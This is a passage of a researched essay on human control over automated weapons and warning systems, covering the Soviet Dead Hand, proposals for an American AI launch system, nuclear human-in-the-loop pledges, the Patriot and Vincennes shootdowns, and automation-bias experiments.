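That apparatus was Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. Much of the public information about it comes from Yarynich, who helped build it, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. Thompson (2009) interviewed Yarynich for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* and described the sequence below.

| Step | What had to happen | What happened otherwise |
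|---|---|---|
| 1 | A senior official switched the system on during a crisis | It stayed dormant |
| 2 | Sensors found signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil | It did not go on to the next step |
| 3 | The links to the General Staff's war room went dead | It shut down after 15 minutes to an hour without further signs of attack |
| 4 | The duty crew in a protected bunker decided to fire | No launch |
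| 5 | Command missiles took off and radioed launch orders to the surviving weapons | The surviving weapons received no order from Perimeter |

The sensors measured ground tremors, radiation and air pressure. Beudot, drawing on Hoffman in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, lists light instead of radiation and says three duty officers were in the bunker. Thompson writes that the person on duty might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old just out of the academy. None of them needed to be an expert on the sensors.

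At every step but the third, a lack of response prevented Perimeter from launching. Nothing happened if no official switched it on, if no sensor registered an explosion, or if no officer acted. At the third step, a failed line to the leaders counted towards a launch because it suggested that they were dead. The line could also have failed for another reason, so the designers required evidence of explosions as well.

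The crew then had to decide whether to retaliate. Yarynich stressed to Thompson that the people in the bunker "can" launch, not that they must. Thompson replied that a soldier alone underground, with a checklist and every sign that the country had been destroyed, would probably just launch. Yarynich said he did not know what he would do himself. Podvig writes that nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew had.

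According to Yarynich, Soviet engineers had designed several fully automatic launch systems, with no crew, before 1985, and the high command rejected them all. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2006) quotes a 1985 document in which Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's military industry department, complained that such a proposal was getting too little attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and told the enemy they had done so. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support at the top and that the system never ran in fully automatic mode.

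Thompson does not record the high command's reasons, but Yarynich's defence of Perimeter suggests one. When Thompson asked what would happen if a virus, an earthquake and a power cut together made the system falsely detect the start of a war, Yarynich answered that at least one human would still be there to stop it.

Many accounts nevertheless describe Perimeter as automatic. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* reports that experts did so for years. Part of the confusion may come from the last step, the launch from the silos. Podvig accepts that missiles could leave their silos without any action by local crews, but says this has little to do with an automatic response. The bunker crew still had to decide whether to launch, but the steps after that were automated, so the silo crews could not refuse.

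Perimeter may also have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch by mistake. After American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first impact. A leader who doubted a warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation remained possible. Yarynich told Thompson that its purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake." Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, said it was meant to cool down "hotheads and extremists" on the Soviet side.

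Yarynich was defending a system he had helped build, but his logic is sound. A leader can listen to an expert who has doubts only if they could survive being wrong, or at least retaliate afterwards. Perimeter made it easier to wait, but it gave the final decision to people who knew much less. It probably still exists. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a Russian report in which General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Rocket Forces, said the system had been modernised.

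### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the aurora. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 km, in view of the Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk. According to Chatham House, it looked like an American Trident missile fired from a submarine and was larger than the rockets Norway had launched before. The radar operators passed on a warning.

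Five weeks earlier, Norway had told its neighbours about the launch in a letter that gave the launch site, the areas where parts of the rocket would fall and a range of dates. The letter seems never to have reached the radar operators. According to one account, the Russian foreign ministry was to blame, while an American senator said the letter got lost in the post. It could have settled the matter for the operators, whose knowledge of radar was no substitute for it.

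In the best-known version, the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin within minutes and he opened his Cheget, the first time a Soviet or Russian leader had done so in response to an alert. If this is true, the system worked in one important respect, because the warning and the military's judgement both reached a leader who could have approved a launch, and they did so in time to avoid one.

The main evidence that the terminals were activated on 25 January is Yeltsin's announcement the next day that he had used his to speak to his military leaders. Podvig doubts that he did. No informed, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. The first press report was also unreliable. The news agency Interfax said that Russian defences had intercepted the rocket, although there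 were none in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later.

Chatham House reports that Russian officials feared an electromagnetic pulse that would blind the radars, and also considered the possibility of an attack on the Kola Peninsula submarine bases. Podvig argues, much as he does about 1983, that even if Yeltsin did hold the call, it could have led at most to the preliminary command. There is no account of anyone sending that command.

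Podvig's argument is stronger. Relations with the United States were good, a single rocket was unlikely to be an attack, and the procedure did not require a quick answer. The incident is therefore better evidence of a failure to pass on information than of a near-launch. It does not show that the same mistake would be harmless now. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks the procedures have probably stayed much the same, but he is inferring this from doctrine and geography.

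### Never by mistake, always on order

Designers of nuclear command systems try to meet two requirements. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, explains that a weapon should never go off without authorisation and should always work when someone orders its use. Engineers call the safeguards against unauthorised detonation "negative controls" and those meant to ensure that a weapon works when ordered "positive controls".

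An override is a negative control, but it is also a possible weakness. If any duty officer could cancel a launch by pressing a button, so could an enemy agent at the same desk or a hacker who learned to send the same signal. If a president needed an engineer's approval to launch, the engineer's death could prevent the launch.

The people responsible for firing may therefore try to weaken a safeguard. Thompson writes that when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered numerical locks on nuclear weapons in 1962, SAC found them irritating and set all the codes to strings of zeros. The Air Force has denied this. If it is true, the locks gave no protection, and according to Thompson the Defense Department did not find out until 1977.

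Podvig reports that Soviet designers tried to quantify the acceptable risk of an unauthorised launch, aiming to make one about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. The target covers only unauthorised launches, so it would not count a launch that a leader properly authorised because of a false alarm. The designers also studied how many people should take part in the decision.

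How much the two requirements conflict depends on what happens after a mistaken refusal. If a country can fire only before the first warheads land, it may lose its whole force because of one wrong veto. If enough weapons will survive, the leader can correct the mistake and launch later. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that considers this enough can give many more people the power to veto a launch. American submarines at sea also make a later launch possible, provided someone is left to send them the order.

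### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States may need to let a computer decide whether to launch. They feared that Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time. Stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six minutes from launch to impact.

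They considered three other answers. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, but this would mean accepting many American deaths before responding. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, an option they called "antithetical to American values". Or it could place weapons near its enemies' borders, so that those countries had equally little time to respond and might prefer to negotiate.

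Their fourth option was an artificial intelligence system. The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, select one of those responses and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin pointed out that this goes much further than Perimeter, because the machine would act on its own assessment of the incoming attack. They acknowledged that AI fails often and cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program can learn to play Go. They said their main concern was the shortage of time, whichever solution the country chose.

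Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, in War on the Rocks, gave more detail. In peacetime, a new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During an attack, the system would either remind the president of the planned response that best fit (manual mode) or carry it out (automatic mode). Several algorithms of different design would have to agree before any data was passed on, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

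The best argument for the automatic mode is that presidents do not take part in the regular exercises, so a president might face the launch decision with only minutes to decide and no experience of it. A long peacetime discussion with experts would be a clear improvement, but a president could have that discussion without building the automatic mode.

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) disputed the claim that the time to respond to an attack is running out. The Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary missile but slower over a long flight, so it gives more warning. The nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon threatens ports but could not reach STRATCOM in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast are a danger to Washington, but they have been for decades.

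O'Brien also argued that a computer would have to decide when its data were at their worst, because an enemy has good reason to feed the sensors false information before a war and to attack the sensors and communications once fighting starts. A computer playing Go doesn't face this problem, since both players can see every piece. He would use AI to help people sort intelligence, and protect the chain of command with mobile command posts, sealed orders aboard submarines and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

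The Washington think tank CSIS accepted that Lowther and McGiffin might be right about the shrinking time to respond, but rejected their solution. It noted that the director of the Pentagon's AI centre was sceptical too.

O'Brien's first objection does not fully answer the fear of a surprise attack on Washington, since an old danger can still be serious. The comparison with Perimeter weakens the proposal more. Perimeter checked for explosions and for lost contact, then left the decision to a crew. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would act on a warning, before anything had exploded, and so would remove the delay in which people have always discovered that an alarm was false. They do not explain in their article how anyone would cancel a response once it had begun.

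Requiring the algorithms to agree would help if they made different mistakes. If three algorithms each failed independently 1 time in 1,000, all three would fail together once in a billion times. But if they relied on the same sensors or had learned from the same records, the same signal could fool all three. If 1 attack-like signal in 10,000 did so, they would fail together 100,000 times as often. When the algorithms disagreed, the decision would go back to a person, who would have less time to make it.

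### What governments have promised

Governments have so far promised to keep people in control. The Arms Control Association has collected their statements, which differ in the steps they cover.

| Statement | Steps it covers | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Keep control and be involved |
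| US, October 2022, reaffirmed May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Be "in the loop" |
| US and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Keep control of it |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Executing the president's decision | Take a positive action |
| China, November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems | Take ultimate responsibility |
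| India, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons | Keep control of them |
| Russia, 2026 | The field of nuclear weapons | Play a decisive role through involvement and judgement |

The American wording got into the 2022 policy review with little debate, partly because people at the Defense Department had more pressing concerns. Chris McGuire, a former official, told ChinaTalk that in 2021, when he suggested ruling out AI for nuclear decisions, they found the idea weird and asked why anyone would do that.

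The statement with China took two more years and is narrower. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, since it consists of the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. It covers the decision but not the warning a leader would base that decision on.

Whether Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would be acceptable depends on the wording of each commitment. It would break the American pledge, because nobody would be in the loop when the system carried out the response. It would also be hard to reconcile with the defence act, under which AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions. But a government could claim that it satisfied the statement with China, because a human had decided months earlier how to respond to a hypothetical attack. The act is the only law in the table, and its section on AI states a policy but no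 penalty.

None of the statements requires the person in control to be an expert. SAC's duty officer in early June 1980, who had orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, would have counted as a human in the loop. So would the colleague who Stanislav Petrov thought would have confirmed the Soviet alarm of 1983. The statements that cover "informing" a decision come closest, because they include the people who assess the warning, but they do not specify what knowledge or evidence those people must have.

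The United Nations has not filled this gap. General Assembly resolution 79/239, on military AI, prompted governments to submit their views. Pakistan urged all nuclear states to promise human control. Russia called human control important but opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control", "predictability" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. Those terms come closest to requiring that a person understand the machine.

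When the Arms Control Association reviewed the subject in July 2026, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made some commitment, and India and Pakistan had issued similar statements. Its list includes nothing from Israel or North Korea. The governments had not agreed on definitions or on limits to AI use in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

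Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, think promises to keep a person in the loop create a false sense of security, because they are hard to verify and the person may trust the machine too much or too little. They propose that governments agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year, and then show that their systems stay below it. American regulators took a similar approach to nuclear power in 1986, when they set a limit of one large release of radiation per million years of reactor operation.

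The calculation starts with how often a fault occurs and multiplies that by the chance that each later safeguard fails. Suppose false attack data appear three times a year, backup equipment misses the error 1 time in 1,000, and the duty officers miss it 1 time in 100. A false warning would reach the president about once in 33,000 years. To meet the target, the president and everyone further down the chain would have to catch all but 1 in 300 of those warnings.

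Saltini and Pan accept that such figures may be impossible to estimate with confidence, particularly for people and organisations. A numerical limit would still give governments a reason to care who is on duty. If better training or a specialist on shift meant that the officers missed only 1 false attack in 1,000, the people after them could miss 1 in 30 of those that reached them and still meet the target.

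## Air-defence missiles that fire within seconds

Perimeter left the decision to fire to a crew in a bunker. The American Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles, can fire without anyone's approval. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, after their crews trusted a computer that was wrong. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an airliner, killing 290 people, although their computer was recording the correct data.

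### How a Patriot battery classifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows the object's path, which operators call a track, and uses its flight profile to identify it. The object might be an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal and so threatens the battery.

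The computer also uses IFF ("identification friend or foe"). The battery sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will not reply, just like an enemy missile.

A Patriot crew's control over a launch depends on the firing mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode the system needs an operator's consent to fire, while in automatic mode the crew can only veto a launch. In either mode the crew can abort the interceptor in flight.

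A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard would have operated during a nuclear war, when people would have accepted great risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace full of other aircraft, where mistakes are much more likely. Yet its automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, and operators can influence an engagement at only a few points.

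When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each step. The Army left the war confident in the system, although Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, and argued the point with the people developing the system and its training, but he did not persuade them.

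In the last days of the same war, an Iraqi missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a Patriot failed to intercept it because of a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave the correction low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

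### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming at them. They sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply and fired, killing both of the Tornado's airmen instantly.

According to the RAF board of inquiry's findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land fitted them. The jet's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted type of IFF, but the battery did not have the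 codes for it. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered an unencrypted challenge either.

The crew had about a minute to decide and little information. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Waiting would probably have prevented the mistake too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats rather than the weapons Iraq had, and had little practice at spotting false alarms.

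Hawley attributes the shootdown to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. But the RAF board wrote that the crew launched the missile, which suggests someone approved the shot. If so, requiring consent gave no more protection than a veto would have, because the person consenting knew only how the computer had classified the target and that the target had not replied.

US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, and listed those rules among the causes of the accident.

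### The F/A-18

According to Ding, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 two days after the Tornado incident. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and hit the battery with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made the launchers ready. About a week later, a Patriot display showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could interfere with each other and create such "ghost tracks".

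The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for the ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The commanders had in effect added a consent step, but the order that gave consent sounded like an order to get ready, so the safeguard worked only if the person giving the order remembered which mode the batteries were in.

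### How often the computer was right

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Including the two friendly aircraft, batteries fired at eleven targets. The computer had classified ten of these as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were. It had classified the other, a Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile. Eleven cases are too few to give reliable rates, but they suggest that crews had better reason to trust the ballistic-missile label than the anti-radiation-missile label.

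The board also pointed out that even rare failures could cause a tragedy. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged, and about 60 batteries monitored them. Two shootdowns in 41,000 missions is about one in 20,000, and a system with that error rate would have about a 95 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 test flights without a mistake. Ding reports that operational tests had nevertheless revealed one of the faults, in which Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but that nobody corrected it or included it in the operators' training.

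The board identified three main failings. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

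### Why Hawley blamed the crews' preparation

Giving operators more control helps only if they know how to use it. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the Army Research Laboratory's work on that question and concluded that the causes of the panic arose long before the alarm.

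Crews trusted Patriot without understanding it, an example of automation bias (relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies). Their training was largely what the Army's own board of inquiry called "rote drills". Success meant completing the steps correctly, so crews did badly in situations the steps did not cover. After 1991 the Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in the crews, and its personnel system still moved operators on before they became truly proficient. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control.

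Hawley's first remedy is to accept that the system can be wrong. Crews should learn from experience when to trust it, and practise on difficult cases that deepen their understanding of how it works. This requires longer courses and postings. He also wants engineers to test prototypes with expert operators while the design can still change. The usual practice is to fix the requirements at the start and leave most testing until the end.

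Ding puts more weight on the design, and doubts that more experienced crews could have done much with so little time and information. The Tornado case partly supports this, because any crew would have seen the same symbol. But a crew that had practised on false alarms might have waited, which would probably have saved the aircraft. The F/A-18 case supports Hawley more strongly, because a tactical director who had the firing mode in mind would have known what the order would do.

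### What changed, and what lasted

The quickest and most drastic change came after the F/A-18 was shot down, when the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot then needed the Air Force's specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for permission, and Hawley thought the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested. A similar restriction was still in force in January 2017.

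The Army accepted that the Patriot system is not always right, added more oversight of firing decisions, and taught trainees how to question the computer's classification, using incidents like those of 2003. But by 2017 courses were not much longer, most of the new material had just been added to the old curriculum, and crews still did not stay in their jobs long enough. In tests of new Patriot software, the same kinds of mistakes still occurred, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley's evidence suggests that the Army kept the changes that needed only a new rule or lesson but mostly never made the ones that needed people to stay in their posts for years.

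### What the Vincennes's computer recorded

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded the whole flight. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared those recordings with the crew's testimony.

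| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,400 feet when the captain decided to fire | 7,800 feet and falling |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Only the type airliners use | Also a military code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Position | Inside its airway, about three nautical miles from the centre | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |

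The Navy was investigating its own ship and cleared the crew of negligence, so its finding that the crew got the data wrong is more credible. Another American ship, the frigate USS Sides, also detected the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code. But the recordings do not show what the captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, and his two senior officers were doing at their own consoles.

The military code probably came from a real aircraft other than the airliner. An operator on the Vincennes read IFF replies by pointing an instrument at an area of sky, and the area did not move with the target. Fogarty found that the operator had selected the airliner as it took off and left the instrument pointing at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have replied, because the weather that day carried signals unusually far. The operator announced an F-14,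 and the crew kept that identification even though the military code never appeared again.

The airliner was also 27 minutes late. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the flight schedule and found no match, partly because the room was dark and the airports were in different time zones.

### Why the crew thought the airliner was descending

Nobody has fully explained the false reports of falling altitude. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that an operator already convinced of an attack unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty thought the operator might also have read out the shrinking distance to the aircraft, and others mistook it for altitude. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missiles struck, when it was falling.

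Ding describes a later theory that a crew member looked up the airliner's old track number. Aegis first called the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the Sides had given it. A few minutes later, 4474 was given to an American naval aircraft more than 100 miles away, which was coming in to land on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would then have seen a plane descending. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but this theory concerns 4474. His timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later reported. The same readout gave its distance as 110 miles, so the operator would have had to read it very hurriedly to mistake it for the airliner.

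The design of the displays made such mistakes easier. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. Operators had to read it as a number on a small display and compare it with earlier readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar systems in Vietnam, had asked in the 1970s for a direct indicator of climb or descent. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. Aegis was deployed without one, and after the shootdown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended looking into adding it.

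A better display might not have been enough, because some of the officers were not looking at the data. The captain's air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his console but passed on reports of a descent without checking them. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain relied on him while directing a gun battle, and had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide after first learning of the threat. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

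Some people judged the aircraft more accurately. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. On the Sides, two men identified an Iranian airliner and said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember being told. The captain of the Sides had separately decided that the aircraft was no threat to his ship. Fogarty's timeline does not show anyone on the Sides passing these judgements to the Vincennes.

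### More doubt or less

The Patriot crews trusted their computer too much, and the Vincennes crew trusted theirs too little. Neither lesson helps the next crew much, because they will not know in advance whether their computer is right. A Patriot crew trained to ignore the display would have let some of the nine ballistic missiles through, but a captain trained to obey it might shoot down another friendly aircraft like the Tornado.

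The two cases are also more alike than they look. The Vincennes crew's mistake began when an operator trusted one instrument reading too much, and the others then overlooked better readings from the same system. Both crews relied on a label, "anti-radiation missile" or "F-14", instead of the evidence behind it. It would have been useful for either crew to make a habit of asking what the label was based on. The Tornado's label was based on a very broad profile and a transponder that did not reply, while the airliner's was based on one brief signal that nobody could get again.

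Asking that question takes only a few seconds, but it helps only if the answer can change the decision to fire. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that it would have on the Vincennes. Standing orders labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so even without the F-14 report the airliner would have counted as a possible attacker. An attacker could also disguise itself by sending a civilian code or flying along an airway. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rogers had already held his fire once, when the airliner came within 20 miles. This supports Crist's view, because it shows that Rogers was still open to evidence. But Crist also ordered a correction to the "assumed enemy" rule, because it put the burden of proof on an airliner that might not hear the ship's warnings.

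### Decisions made before the alarm

By the earlier estimate, an engineer on call at home would need about eight minutes to help with a nuclear warning. The Patriot crew had one minute, so experts on a system this fast have to do nearly all their work before the target appears.

| Roughly when | Decision | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Years before | Whether the display shows an aircraft climbing or descending | Vincennes |
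| Months before | What counts as an anti-radiation missile, and whether crews practise on false alarms | Tornado |
| Days before | Which routes friendly aircraft fly, and which IFF codes each battery has | Tornado |
| Days before | What label an unidentified aircraft starts with | Vincennes |
| Hours before | Firing mode, and whether launchers are on standby | F/A-18 |
| Seconds before | Fire, wait or abort | All three |

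Several of these decisions could have prevented a shootdown without requiring more of the crew in the last minute. If planners had narrowed the criteria to weapons Iraq had, the computer might never have classified the Tornado as a missile. A return route that avoided the Patriot batteries would have protected the aircraft even with a broken transponder, which is why the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors. In the Gulf, each American ship had only one radio that could reach civilian aircraft, and it was set to the emergency frequency. Retuning it could take an hour, so nobody on the Vincennes could quickly ask air traffic controllers about the flight.

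The firing mode matters most because it decides what happens if the crew does nothing. It can also differ by target. The batteries in the F/A-18 incident were in an automatic mode specific to ballistic missiles, so a commander could allow automatic fire against those and require consent before firing at anti-radiation missiles. That split would have fit the computer's record in Iraq, but it would not have saved the F/A-18, which was shot down because of a false ballistic missile track. Preventing that shootdown would have required moving the radars apart or checking the track against another sensor that did not share their interference.

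Every restriction also gives a real missile a better chance of getting through. Safe corridors can hide an attacker, and narrow criteria can miss a weapon that nobody expected. The two Patriot shootdowns killed three people, while the one missile that got through at Dhahran killed 28. A rule that prevented both shootdowns but let in one missile like that would have caused more deaths than it prevented. Most missiles that get through would do less harm, so whether a restriction saves lives overall depends on how many missiles are coming and how many friendly aircraft are in the sky. Experts can estimate both numbers before a battery goes on duty and revise the firing mode as the numbers change.

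## How well people correct a machine in experiments

The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns showed that a crew can trust a computer too much or too little, but not how often people make each mistake. Researchers can measure this by giving people both right and wrong advice from a machine and counting how much of each they accept. They look for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

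### Why operators lose the skill to take over

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a factory or an aircraft can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when the machine fails. But physical skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again when it breaks down, which is when the job takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time still relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

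Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer decides faster than a person can, using more information, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called such monitoring an "impossible task".

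Bainbridge's main remedy was practice, either at the real controls or in a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the practice should teach general strategies rather than set responses. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience of failure. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

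### Missed events and false instructions

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier measured two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. A commission error is following the machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka described an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. All of them had gauges and a map, and half also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Those with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

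| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved performance overall, but it introduced errors that students without it rarely made or could not make. Overconfidence in the aid does not fully explain these errors. The aid announced 94 per cent of events, and the students using it estimated only about 81 per cent, yet they still followed two thirds of its wrong instructions.

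Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator experiment in which virtually all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. Afterwards, the pilots said the message alone was not enough evidence for a shutdown.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 more students. Those told they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions, and those told they must check it followed 3.31. A third group, who were also taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. The training did not reduce missed events. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor adding a second crew member made a difference to either kind of error. The crew result is a warning for any command post that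 relies on two people watching the same screen, though it is less relevant to a missile crew in which each officer must act before a launch.

Another of Skitka's studies helps explain why people did not catch the wrong instructions. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer indicated a problem in one engine while its gauges indicated a problem in the other. They were also told how reliable each source was. They generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who follow a wrong instruction have usually failed to look at the other evidence, rather than looked at it and dismissed it. This fits the alarms of June 1980, when officers had evidence from both the computer and other sources in front of them.

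### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task to study how well people correct a machine. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the aircraft's features hidden. In most of these ten rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

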